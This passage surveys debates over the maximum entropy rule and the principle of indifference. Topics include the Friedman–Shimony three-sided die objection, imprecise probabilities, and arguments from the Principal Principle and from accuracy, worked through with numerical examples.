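In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that the entropy rule conflicts with ordinary updating. The argument is clearest for a die with three faces, numbered 1, 2 and 3, a version that Jos Uffink later discussed. Someone who knows nothing else about it gives each face 1/3. If they learn that the mean is r, the entropy rule again makes each probability a fixed multiple x of the one before, so that

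p₂ = 1/(1 + x + 1/x).

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, p₂ is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only if x = 1, which means r = 2. For a mean of 2.5, the three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

The sum and product rules require the present probability of a two to equal the average of its possible later values, each weighted by the probability of learning the corresponding mean. None of the later values exceeds 1/3, so their average can be 1/3 only if a person who claims to know nothing about the die is certain, before any evidence, that its mean is 2.

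The original argument required one face to have a number equal to the mean of all the faces, and an ordinary die has no such face. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removes this restriction. If one averages the maximum entropy distributions for different means and plots the resulting probabilities against the numbers on the faces, the curve bends upwards throughout unless all the weight lies on the uniform distribution. Such a curve can take the same value at most twice, so it cannot give all six faces the required probability of 1/6.

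Arthur Hobson was willing to accept the certainty because predictions can be "certain" relative to incomplete data and still turn out wrong. Shimony replies that almost every off-centre position of the die's centre of mass would change the long-run average, so certainty about the average requires giving all these positions together a probability of zero. It is hard to see how ignorance could justify that, and Jaynes above all wanted probabilities to acknowledge ignorance.

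Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" mean the same thing, so it is no surprise that they lead to the same distribution. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, objected that the two statements are equivalent only if one already accepts the entropy rule. Only the first gives positive information about the mean. Also, a person whose current expectation is 2 need not be certain that further evidence will leave it at 2.

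Caticha traces the paradox to a broken symmetry. Averaging over the unknown mean makes face 2 less probable than the others. But if we renumbered the faces so that 1 became 2, 2 became 3 and 3 became 1, averaging over the unknown mean of the new numbers would make the original face 1 the least probable. If we are equally ignorant about both means, we have no reason to single out either. Caticha concludes that an unknown mean should count as a constraint only if we know that this particular mean is relevant to the die. Otherwise, we should ignore it and keep the probability of each face at 1/3.

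This is a good use of renaming, and it explains why the averaged distribution does not express complete ignorance. But it does not fully answer Friedman and Shimony. Every die has some long-run average, whether or not we think it relevant, and Caticha allows us to apply the entropy rule if we learn its value. The values we might learn must then still average out to 1/3.

### Constraints and events

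A constraint on probabilities is not an event. "The die shows an odd number" is true or false of a throw, so it has a prior probability and we can condition on it. "Your expected value should be 4.5" is an instruction for assigning probabilities to throws. It corresponds to no set of outcomes, so the sum and product rules do not connect the probabilities before and after we adopt it.

Bayesian conditioning and Jaynes's rule agree when the information is that an event occurred. If we require "odd" to have probability 1, the distribution with the greatest relative entropy is the prior conditioned on "odd". For this reason, Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, treats both as special cases of one method. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, argues that where they differ, the difference counts against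 conditioning. On his view, beliefs at any time should fit the evidence at that time, and no formula need link them to earlier beliefs.

The reply removes the formal contradiction but leaves a problem. Suppose that someone with the three-sided die will be told its mean tomorrow. Today they would pay up to 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a two comes up. They know that tomorrow they will value the ticket at 33 cents if the mean is exactly 2 and at less otherwise. It would be odd to pay the full 33 cents today, even if tomorrow's information is called a constraint.

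Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, examines where constraints come from. In practice we have data, and we need a further rule to turn them into a constraint, usually by setting an expected value equal to an observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's justification of this step unsatisfactory, and shows that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends on which rule we adopt.

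An observed average, unlike an expected value, is an event. Suppose that four throws of an ordinary die total 18, an average of 4.5. Of the 1,296 possible sequences, 80 have this total, of which 25 begin with a six and 3 with a one. If all sequences were equally probable before the total was known, the probability that the first throw was a six is now 25/80, or 0.3125, and the probability that it was a one is 3/80, or 0.0375. As the number of throws grows and the average stays at 4.5, these probabilities approach 0.347 and 0.054, the values that the entropy rule gives.

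So conditioning on the average leads to Jaynes's distribution, but only for a throw that belongs to the series. Equal weights on all sequences make the throws independent, as in Carnap's c†, so the probability of a six on the next throw is still 1/6. A person who instead begins with an even distribution over the possible biases of the die will learn from the series. After a very long series that averages 4.5, they will assign a six on the next throw a probability of 0.342, the value in the "Average" column.

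## Whether symmetric information requires equal probabilities

Counting cases, averaging and maximizing entropy can give different probabilities, but all three methods assume that a person's information fixes one probability for each proposition. Many philosophers and statisticians deny this, even when the information is symmetric.

Suppose a stranger hears that exactly one of two sisters, Ada and Bea, has won a prize, and knows nothing else that bears on which one won. Let A₁ be the proposition that Ada won and A₂ the proposition that Bea won. The stranger assigns a probability of 0.7 to A₁ and 0.3 to A₂.

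These numbers add up to 1, as the sum rule requires, and the stranger can use the product rule to update them on any later news. A bookmaker also cannot use them to guarantee the stranger a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who assigns 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation. This person would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false, losing $5 whatever happens. The stranger would pay $70 and $30 for such tickets, a total of $100, which is what the pair returns.

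The assignment still violates Jaynes's desideratum because listing Bea first would change the probability of the first proposition from 0.7 to 0.3. The robot that favoured the blue envelope violated it in the same way.

It is less clear that this makes the stranger inconsistent. They give "Ada won" the same probability, 0.7, in either order. A contradiction arises only if we add Van Horn's assumption that the probability must depend only on the form of the query and premise. Without that assumption, the preference for Ada is unexplained rather than contradictory. That is still a fault, because we usually expect beliefs to be based on evidence, whereas a preference for tea over coffee needs no explanation.

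### One permitted answer or several

Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, which on the usual view means any prior that obeys the probability rules. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, so they would ask the stranger what evidence supports the extra 0.2 for Ada. No evidence can, because whatever the stranger knows in Ada's favour, the stranger also knows in Bea's.

The subjective Bayesian can reply that no evidence supports 0.5 either. *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable* (Landes, Wallmann and Williamson, 2021) defends indifference but grants that every precise degree of belief is an equally substantive commitment, because each commits a person to certain bets. Only 0.5, however, avoids a choice between the sisters. Someone who settles on 0.7 must also decide which sister gets it, and the information gives no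 basis for that decision. This is a good reason to find 0.5 attractive, but it does not show that 0.5 is obligatory.

The disagreement is about how many responses a body of evidence permits. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack considers only whether a person leans towards one proposition, towards the other, or neither way, without assigning numbers. He uses "uniqueness" for the view that the evidence always requires exactly one of these attitudes, and "extreme permissivism" for the view that the same evidence sometimes permits a person to lean either way.

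Novack finds it natural that the rules of rationality should treat the two propositions alike when the evidence is symmetric. A rule that forbids the stranger to lean towards either sister does this, but so does a rule that permits the stranger to lean towards either. The requirement excludes only rules that treat the sisters differently, such as one that permits a lean towards Ada but forbids a lean towards Bea. Novack shows that, if the rules meet this requirement, the principle of indifference is equivalent to uniqueness.

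The renaming argument has the same gap. Suppose several probability functions are permissible, and the whole collection must stay the same when A₁ and A₂ are swapped. If the collection contains a function that gives Ada 0.7 and Bea 0.3, it must also contain the reverse, but each function can still give the sisters unequal probabilities. The requirement forces a function to give each sister 1/2 only if it is the only one in the collection. Jaynes needed a single function for the robot he was designing, so an uneven choice would have been arbitrary, but someone who asks which beliefs are reasonable does not have to choose just one function.

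The permissive view has the awkward consequence that a stranger who assigns Ada 0.7, but thinks 0.3 would have been just as reasonable, must admit that they hold 0.7 only because they happened to start there. Subjective Bayesians often reply that the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a report arrives that is nine times as probable if Bea won as if Ada won. The probability that Ada won falls from 0.7 to about 0.21, or from 0.3 to about 0.05, and a second such report brings both figures below 0.03. The reply is fair when evidence is plentiful, but it does not help someone who has to bet on the sisters today.

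### Leaving the probability open

Another response is to reject the demand for a single number. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, distinguishes risk, where we can assign a probability, from uncertainty, where we cannot. He considers uncertainty our default state and moving from it to risk "a cognitive achievement", which he thinks indifference principles make trivial.

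On the imprecise view, a set of distributions represents a person's state of belief. The stranger's set could contain every distribution that gives A₁ a probability p and A₂ a probability 1 − p, for all p from 0 to 1. Swapping the sisters turns

(p, 1 − p) into (1 − p, p).

Swapping the two probabilities in any pair gives another pair in the set, and swapping again restores the original, so the swap leaves the set unchanged. Both propositions have the same range of probabilities, from 0 to 1. This state of belief fully respects the symmetry without assigning either proposition a probability of 1/2.

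Many other sets have the same property, including the set of all distributions with p between 0.3 and 0.7, and the set that contains only (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The only single-member set with this property is the one containing (1/2, 1/2). So the symmetry alone does not imply 1/2, but it does when combined with Jaynes's first desideratum, which represents each plausibility by one real number.

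Imprecise probabilities also avoid the conflict between partitions. We can assign the range from 0 to 1 to the proposition that a cube's side is short, whether we describe the cube by its length or its volume. But in *Principles of Indifference*, Eva reports two serious objections from the philosopher Susanna Rinard. Most versions of this approach require people to be indifferent between propositions they should distinguish, and most make it impossible to learn from experience.

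To see the problem with learning, suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the set contains every way of dividing probability between these two hypotheses. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds in favour of 0.9 by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But the set also contains distributions that started with odds of a trillion to one against 0.9, or any longer odds, so the probability of another head still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, as it did before.

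A narrower set would allow learning, but its limits need a justification, and they cannot be the same for every partition. If each case in every partition must have a probability of at least 0.1, the probabilities in a partition of eleven cases add up to more than 1. Rinard argues that retreating to narrower ranges leads to incoherence, and this example shows how that can happen.

New information can also make an imprecise belief less definite. Suppose a fair coin, independent of the prize, is about to be tossed, and the stranger then learns that it will land heads if and only if Ada won. Before this news, heads had probability 1/2 in every distribution. Afterwards, heads has probability p in the distribution that gave Ada p, so its probability now ranges from 0 to 1. Critics count this effect, called dilation, against imprecision. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, reply that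 similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories.

### Evidential symmetry and comparative confidence

The philosopher Roger White keeps precise probabilities and defends indifference as the conditional claim that if the evidence for two propositions is symmetric, a person should be equally confident in them. Novack explains White's answer to the partition problem with the example of a factory that makes square plates with sides up to 2 inches long. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side below 1 inch than one above it, or to expect an area between 0 and 1 square inch than one between 1 and 2.

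White argues that the two symmetries cannot both be real. A side below 1 inch is equivalent to an area below 1 square inch. If both symmetries held, and if evidential symmetry is transitive, an area between 1 and 2 square inches would be exactly as well supported as a side between 1 and 2 inches, which is equivalent to an area between 1 and 4 square inches. But the second possibility includes the first and more, so it must have more support. At least one of the apparent symmetries is therefore an illusion, and the principle never assigns conflicting probabilities.

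Novack objects that this gives up the claim that complete ignorance about two propositions makes the evidence for them symmetric, a claim that defenders of the principle of indifference value just as much. If one of the factory's symmetries fails, we must have some reason to favour a length or an area, but we know nothing that could be one.

Novack prefers to reject transitivity. Suppose a witness glimpses a getaway car and the police show colour swatches in pairs. The witness cannot distinguish neighbouring swatches, such as 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, and so has no more reason to pick one than the other. Yet swatch 1 may clearly match the car better than swatch 1,000. Novack uses further examples to reject a weaker assumption that would bring the factory problem back. He accepts that his solution conflicts with the view that degrees of belief must obey the probability rules. Under his version of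 indifference, the stranger therefore must not lean towards Ada, but need not give her a probability of 1/2.

White's version gives each sister a probability of 1/2 if the evidence is symmetric. We can test for symmetry by renaming when the premise is a formula, but White's principle is meant to apply to every kind of information. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that neither his defence of indifference nor his separate case against permissivism succeeds.

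Eva replaces numerical probabilities with comparative judgments, such as "I am more confident in this than in that" or "I am equally confident in both". Under the obvious comparative version of the principle of indifference, people without evidence should be equally confident in all the cases on any list. This principle is consistent, but it leads to Norton's state of ignorance. Eva rejects the principle because a person in that state would not pay a cent to add more winning cases to a bet.

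He therefore abandons the assumption that a person must compare every pair of propositions. The stranger can then decline to rank A₁ against A₂, which treats the sisters alike without making the two propositions equally probable. Eva argues that a principle of indifference built on this idea gives consistent advice on every partition and still lets people learn. But a stranger who has to price a bet on Ada gets less guidance from having no comparison than from a probability of 1/2.

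### From known chances to equal probabilities

Some arguments for indifference do not use renaming. One starts from a rule that many subjective Bayesians accept, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle: if you know that the objective chance of A is x, you should believe A to degree x, unless you have other information that overrides the chance, such as a report that A has already happened. Lewis called information that does not override the chance "admissible".

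Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, consider two medical-style tests, each with a positive or a negative result. You know only that the first test has a 0.8 chance of being positive, which we can call A. Let F be the proposition that the second test is positive, and let f be your probability for F. Hawthorne and colleagues make two claims about admissibility:

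- If you have no information that makes F relevant to A, learning F does not override the chance of A.
- If you have no information relevant to F, learning that A and F are both true or both false does not override it either.

By the first claim, A has probability 0.8 whether or not you learn F, so A and F are independent. Both are then true with probability 0.8f, and both are false with probability 0.2(1 − f). If you learn that they agree, the probability of A becomes

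0.8f / [0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)].

The second claim requires this to equal 0.8, which happens only if f = 1/2. With f = 0.7, the news would have raised the probability of A to about 0.90, and with f = 0.3, it would have lowered it to about 0.63. By the same calculation, f must be 1/2 for any chance of A strictly between 0 and 1. Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that you cannot consistently follow known chances while treating indifference as optional.

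Landes and colleagues restrict F to atomic propositions, meaning those without logical structure. Without this restriction, the four combinations of two atomic propositions would each get probability 1/2, adding up to 2 instead of 1. The result therefore depends on which statements count as atomic. Landes and colleagues accept that people with different languages may give the same proposition different probabilities.

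Richard Pettigrew rejects the second claim in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*. On his test of admissibility, which is based on Isaac Levi's work, information is admissible for A only if A has the same chance with it as without it under every possible chance function. The information that A and F have the same truth value fails this test. For all you know, F has a chance of 0.7 and is independent of A, in which case the information raises the chance of A from 0.8 to 0.90. Pettigrew's version of the claim requires only that you have no information linking F to A, whereas the original requires that you have no information about F at all. His objection works against both, because someone with no information about F cannot rule out that its chance is 0.7.

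Pettigrew also gives a direct counterexample. Let F be the proposition that a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour. Without evidence, any chance from 0 to 1 is possible. Someone who divides their confidence equally between a chance of 0.6 and a chance of 0.8 gives F a probability of 0.7. If they suppose that either chance is the true one, the probability they give F equals that chance, so they obey Levi's form of the Principal Principle without being indifferent about F.

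Landes and colleagues answer that Levi's test makes the Principal Principle apply in too few cases. A windsurfer might know that a coin in Quito has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and also that high tide at the local beach is at 8.51 tomorrow morning. Some possible chance functions connect the tide with the coin, so under Levi's test the information about the tide is inadmissible. The windsurfer could then favour those functions and believe in heads to degree 0.99. Pettigrew accepts verdicts of this kind for someone who starts with no evidence, because ruling them out would presuppose indifference between the possible connections. Still, most people who accept the Principal Principle do not intend it to let a tide table override a known chance.

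To support the second claim, Landes and colleagues describe a goat farmer who knows that the next kid, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. The farmer learns that Ashley and Francis are identical twins, so either both are brown or neither is. With no other evidence about Francis, it seems reasonable to keep 0.7 for Ashley.

The verdict about the goats is right because identical twins match whatever their colour, so learning that two goats are twins does not favour brown. Learning only that two independent propositions, A and F, have the same truth value is different. If f is the probability of F, the propositions agree with probability f if A is true and 1 − f if A is false. Learning that they agree therefore leaves the probability of A unchanged only if f is already 1/2. Someone who gives F a probability of 0.7 has no reason to accept the second claim, unless they have independently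 accepted indifference about F.

Hart and Titelbaum make the same point with a horse race. Six horses are running, you give Speedy a 1/6 probability of winning, and you learn that a fair coin landed heads if and only if Speedy won. Your probability for heads then falls to 1/6. Landes and colleagues reply that their claim does not cover this case, because "Speedy won" is either not atomic or comes with information about the other horses. The example therefore doesn't contradict their claim, but it weakens the intuition behind it by showing that learning a biconditional of this kind can move your probability away from a known chance. Landes and colleagues also note that White used a similar assumption in his own argument.

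Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, show that the conclusion follows without anything resembling the Principal Principle. Landes and colleagues describe the remaining assumptions as independence conditions and reply that the Principal Principle and their two claims explain why these conditions hold. On either account, F has probability 1/2 for any chance of A strictly between 0 and 1.

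A stronger form of indifference actually conflicts with the Principal Principle. Gallow (2020), in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, takes a language with two atomic statements, A and "the chance of A is 1/3". Equal weights on the four combinations make A and its negation equally probable given that the chance of A is 1/3. The Principal Principle requires A to have probability 1/3 in that situation:

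| Case | Equal weights | One assignment that follows the chance |
|---|---|---|
| A is true, its chance is 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| A is false, its chance is 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true, its chance is not 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false, its chance is not 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Both columns give each atomic statement a probability of 1/2, so the conflict does not affect the weaker conclusion of Hawthorne and colleagues. Van Horn could avoid the conflict by adding to the premise that a chance of 1/3 means there are three hidden states, exactly one of which makes A true. Gallow (2023), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, suggests another solution, requiring equal probabilities for evidentially symmetric propositions without assuming that all complete descriptions are symmetric in the absence of evidence. This principle, which is of the same kind as White's, avoids the conflict because it leaves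 open which possibilities are symmetric.

### Guarding against the worst error

Pettigrew has his own argument for indifference, based on the accuracy of beliefs. A belief is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of these squared distances over all the propositions. If the stranger gives Ada 0.7 and Bea 0.3, the inaccuracy is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if Bea won and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if Ada won.

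| Probability for Ada | Inaccuracy if Ada won | Inaccuracy if Bea won | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

For any probability p for Ada, the two inaccuracies are 2(1 − p)² and 2p². The larger is smallest when p = 1/2. Pettigrew argued in 2016 that a person without evidence should minimize the worst-case inaccuracy, since unequal probabilities risk more inaccuracy than necessary. Gallow notes that Williamson defends equal probabilities similarly, but counts losses from decisions instead of inaccuracy.

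The argument explains what could be wrong with an unsupported 0.7 without mentioning labels. But the stranger can answer it. By their own probabilities, they expect an inaccuracy of

0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42

if they keep 0.7, and 0.50 if they switch to 1/2. They have a reason to switch only if they already accept that a person without evidence should ignore such expectations and guard against the worst case. The rule also depends on the list of cases, just as counting does.

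Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the resulting probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience. If the cases are complete descriptions of a crate of apples, the rule yields Carnap's c†, under which examining some of the apples doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. Myrvold concludes that if learning should be possible, we have grounds to reject such extreme caution.

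In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) no longer requires equal probabilities, although he still permits them and the inductive scepticism they bring. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz traces the new position to William James's idea that what we should believe depends partly on our attitude to the risk of error. On this view, people with the same evidence can rationally start from different probabilities because they differ in how much they fear being wrong.

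Myrvold mentions a criterion, which Pettigrew had also considered, that takes a weighted average of the inaccuracy in the best and worst cases. Suppose the stranger weights the best case 0.7 and the worst case 0.3. The average inaccuracy is then 0.50 if Ada and Bea each get 1/2, but it falls to its minimum, 0.42, if one sister gets 0.7 and the other 0.3. The criterion is symmetric between the sisters, since 0.7 for Ada scores the same as 0.7 for Bea, and the stranger may pick either.
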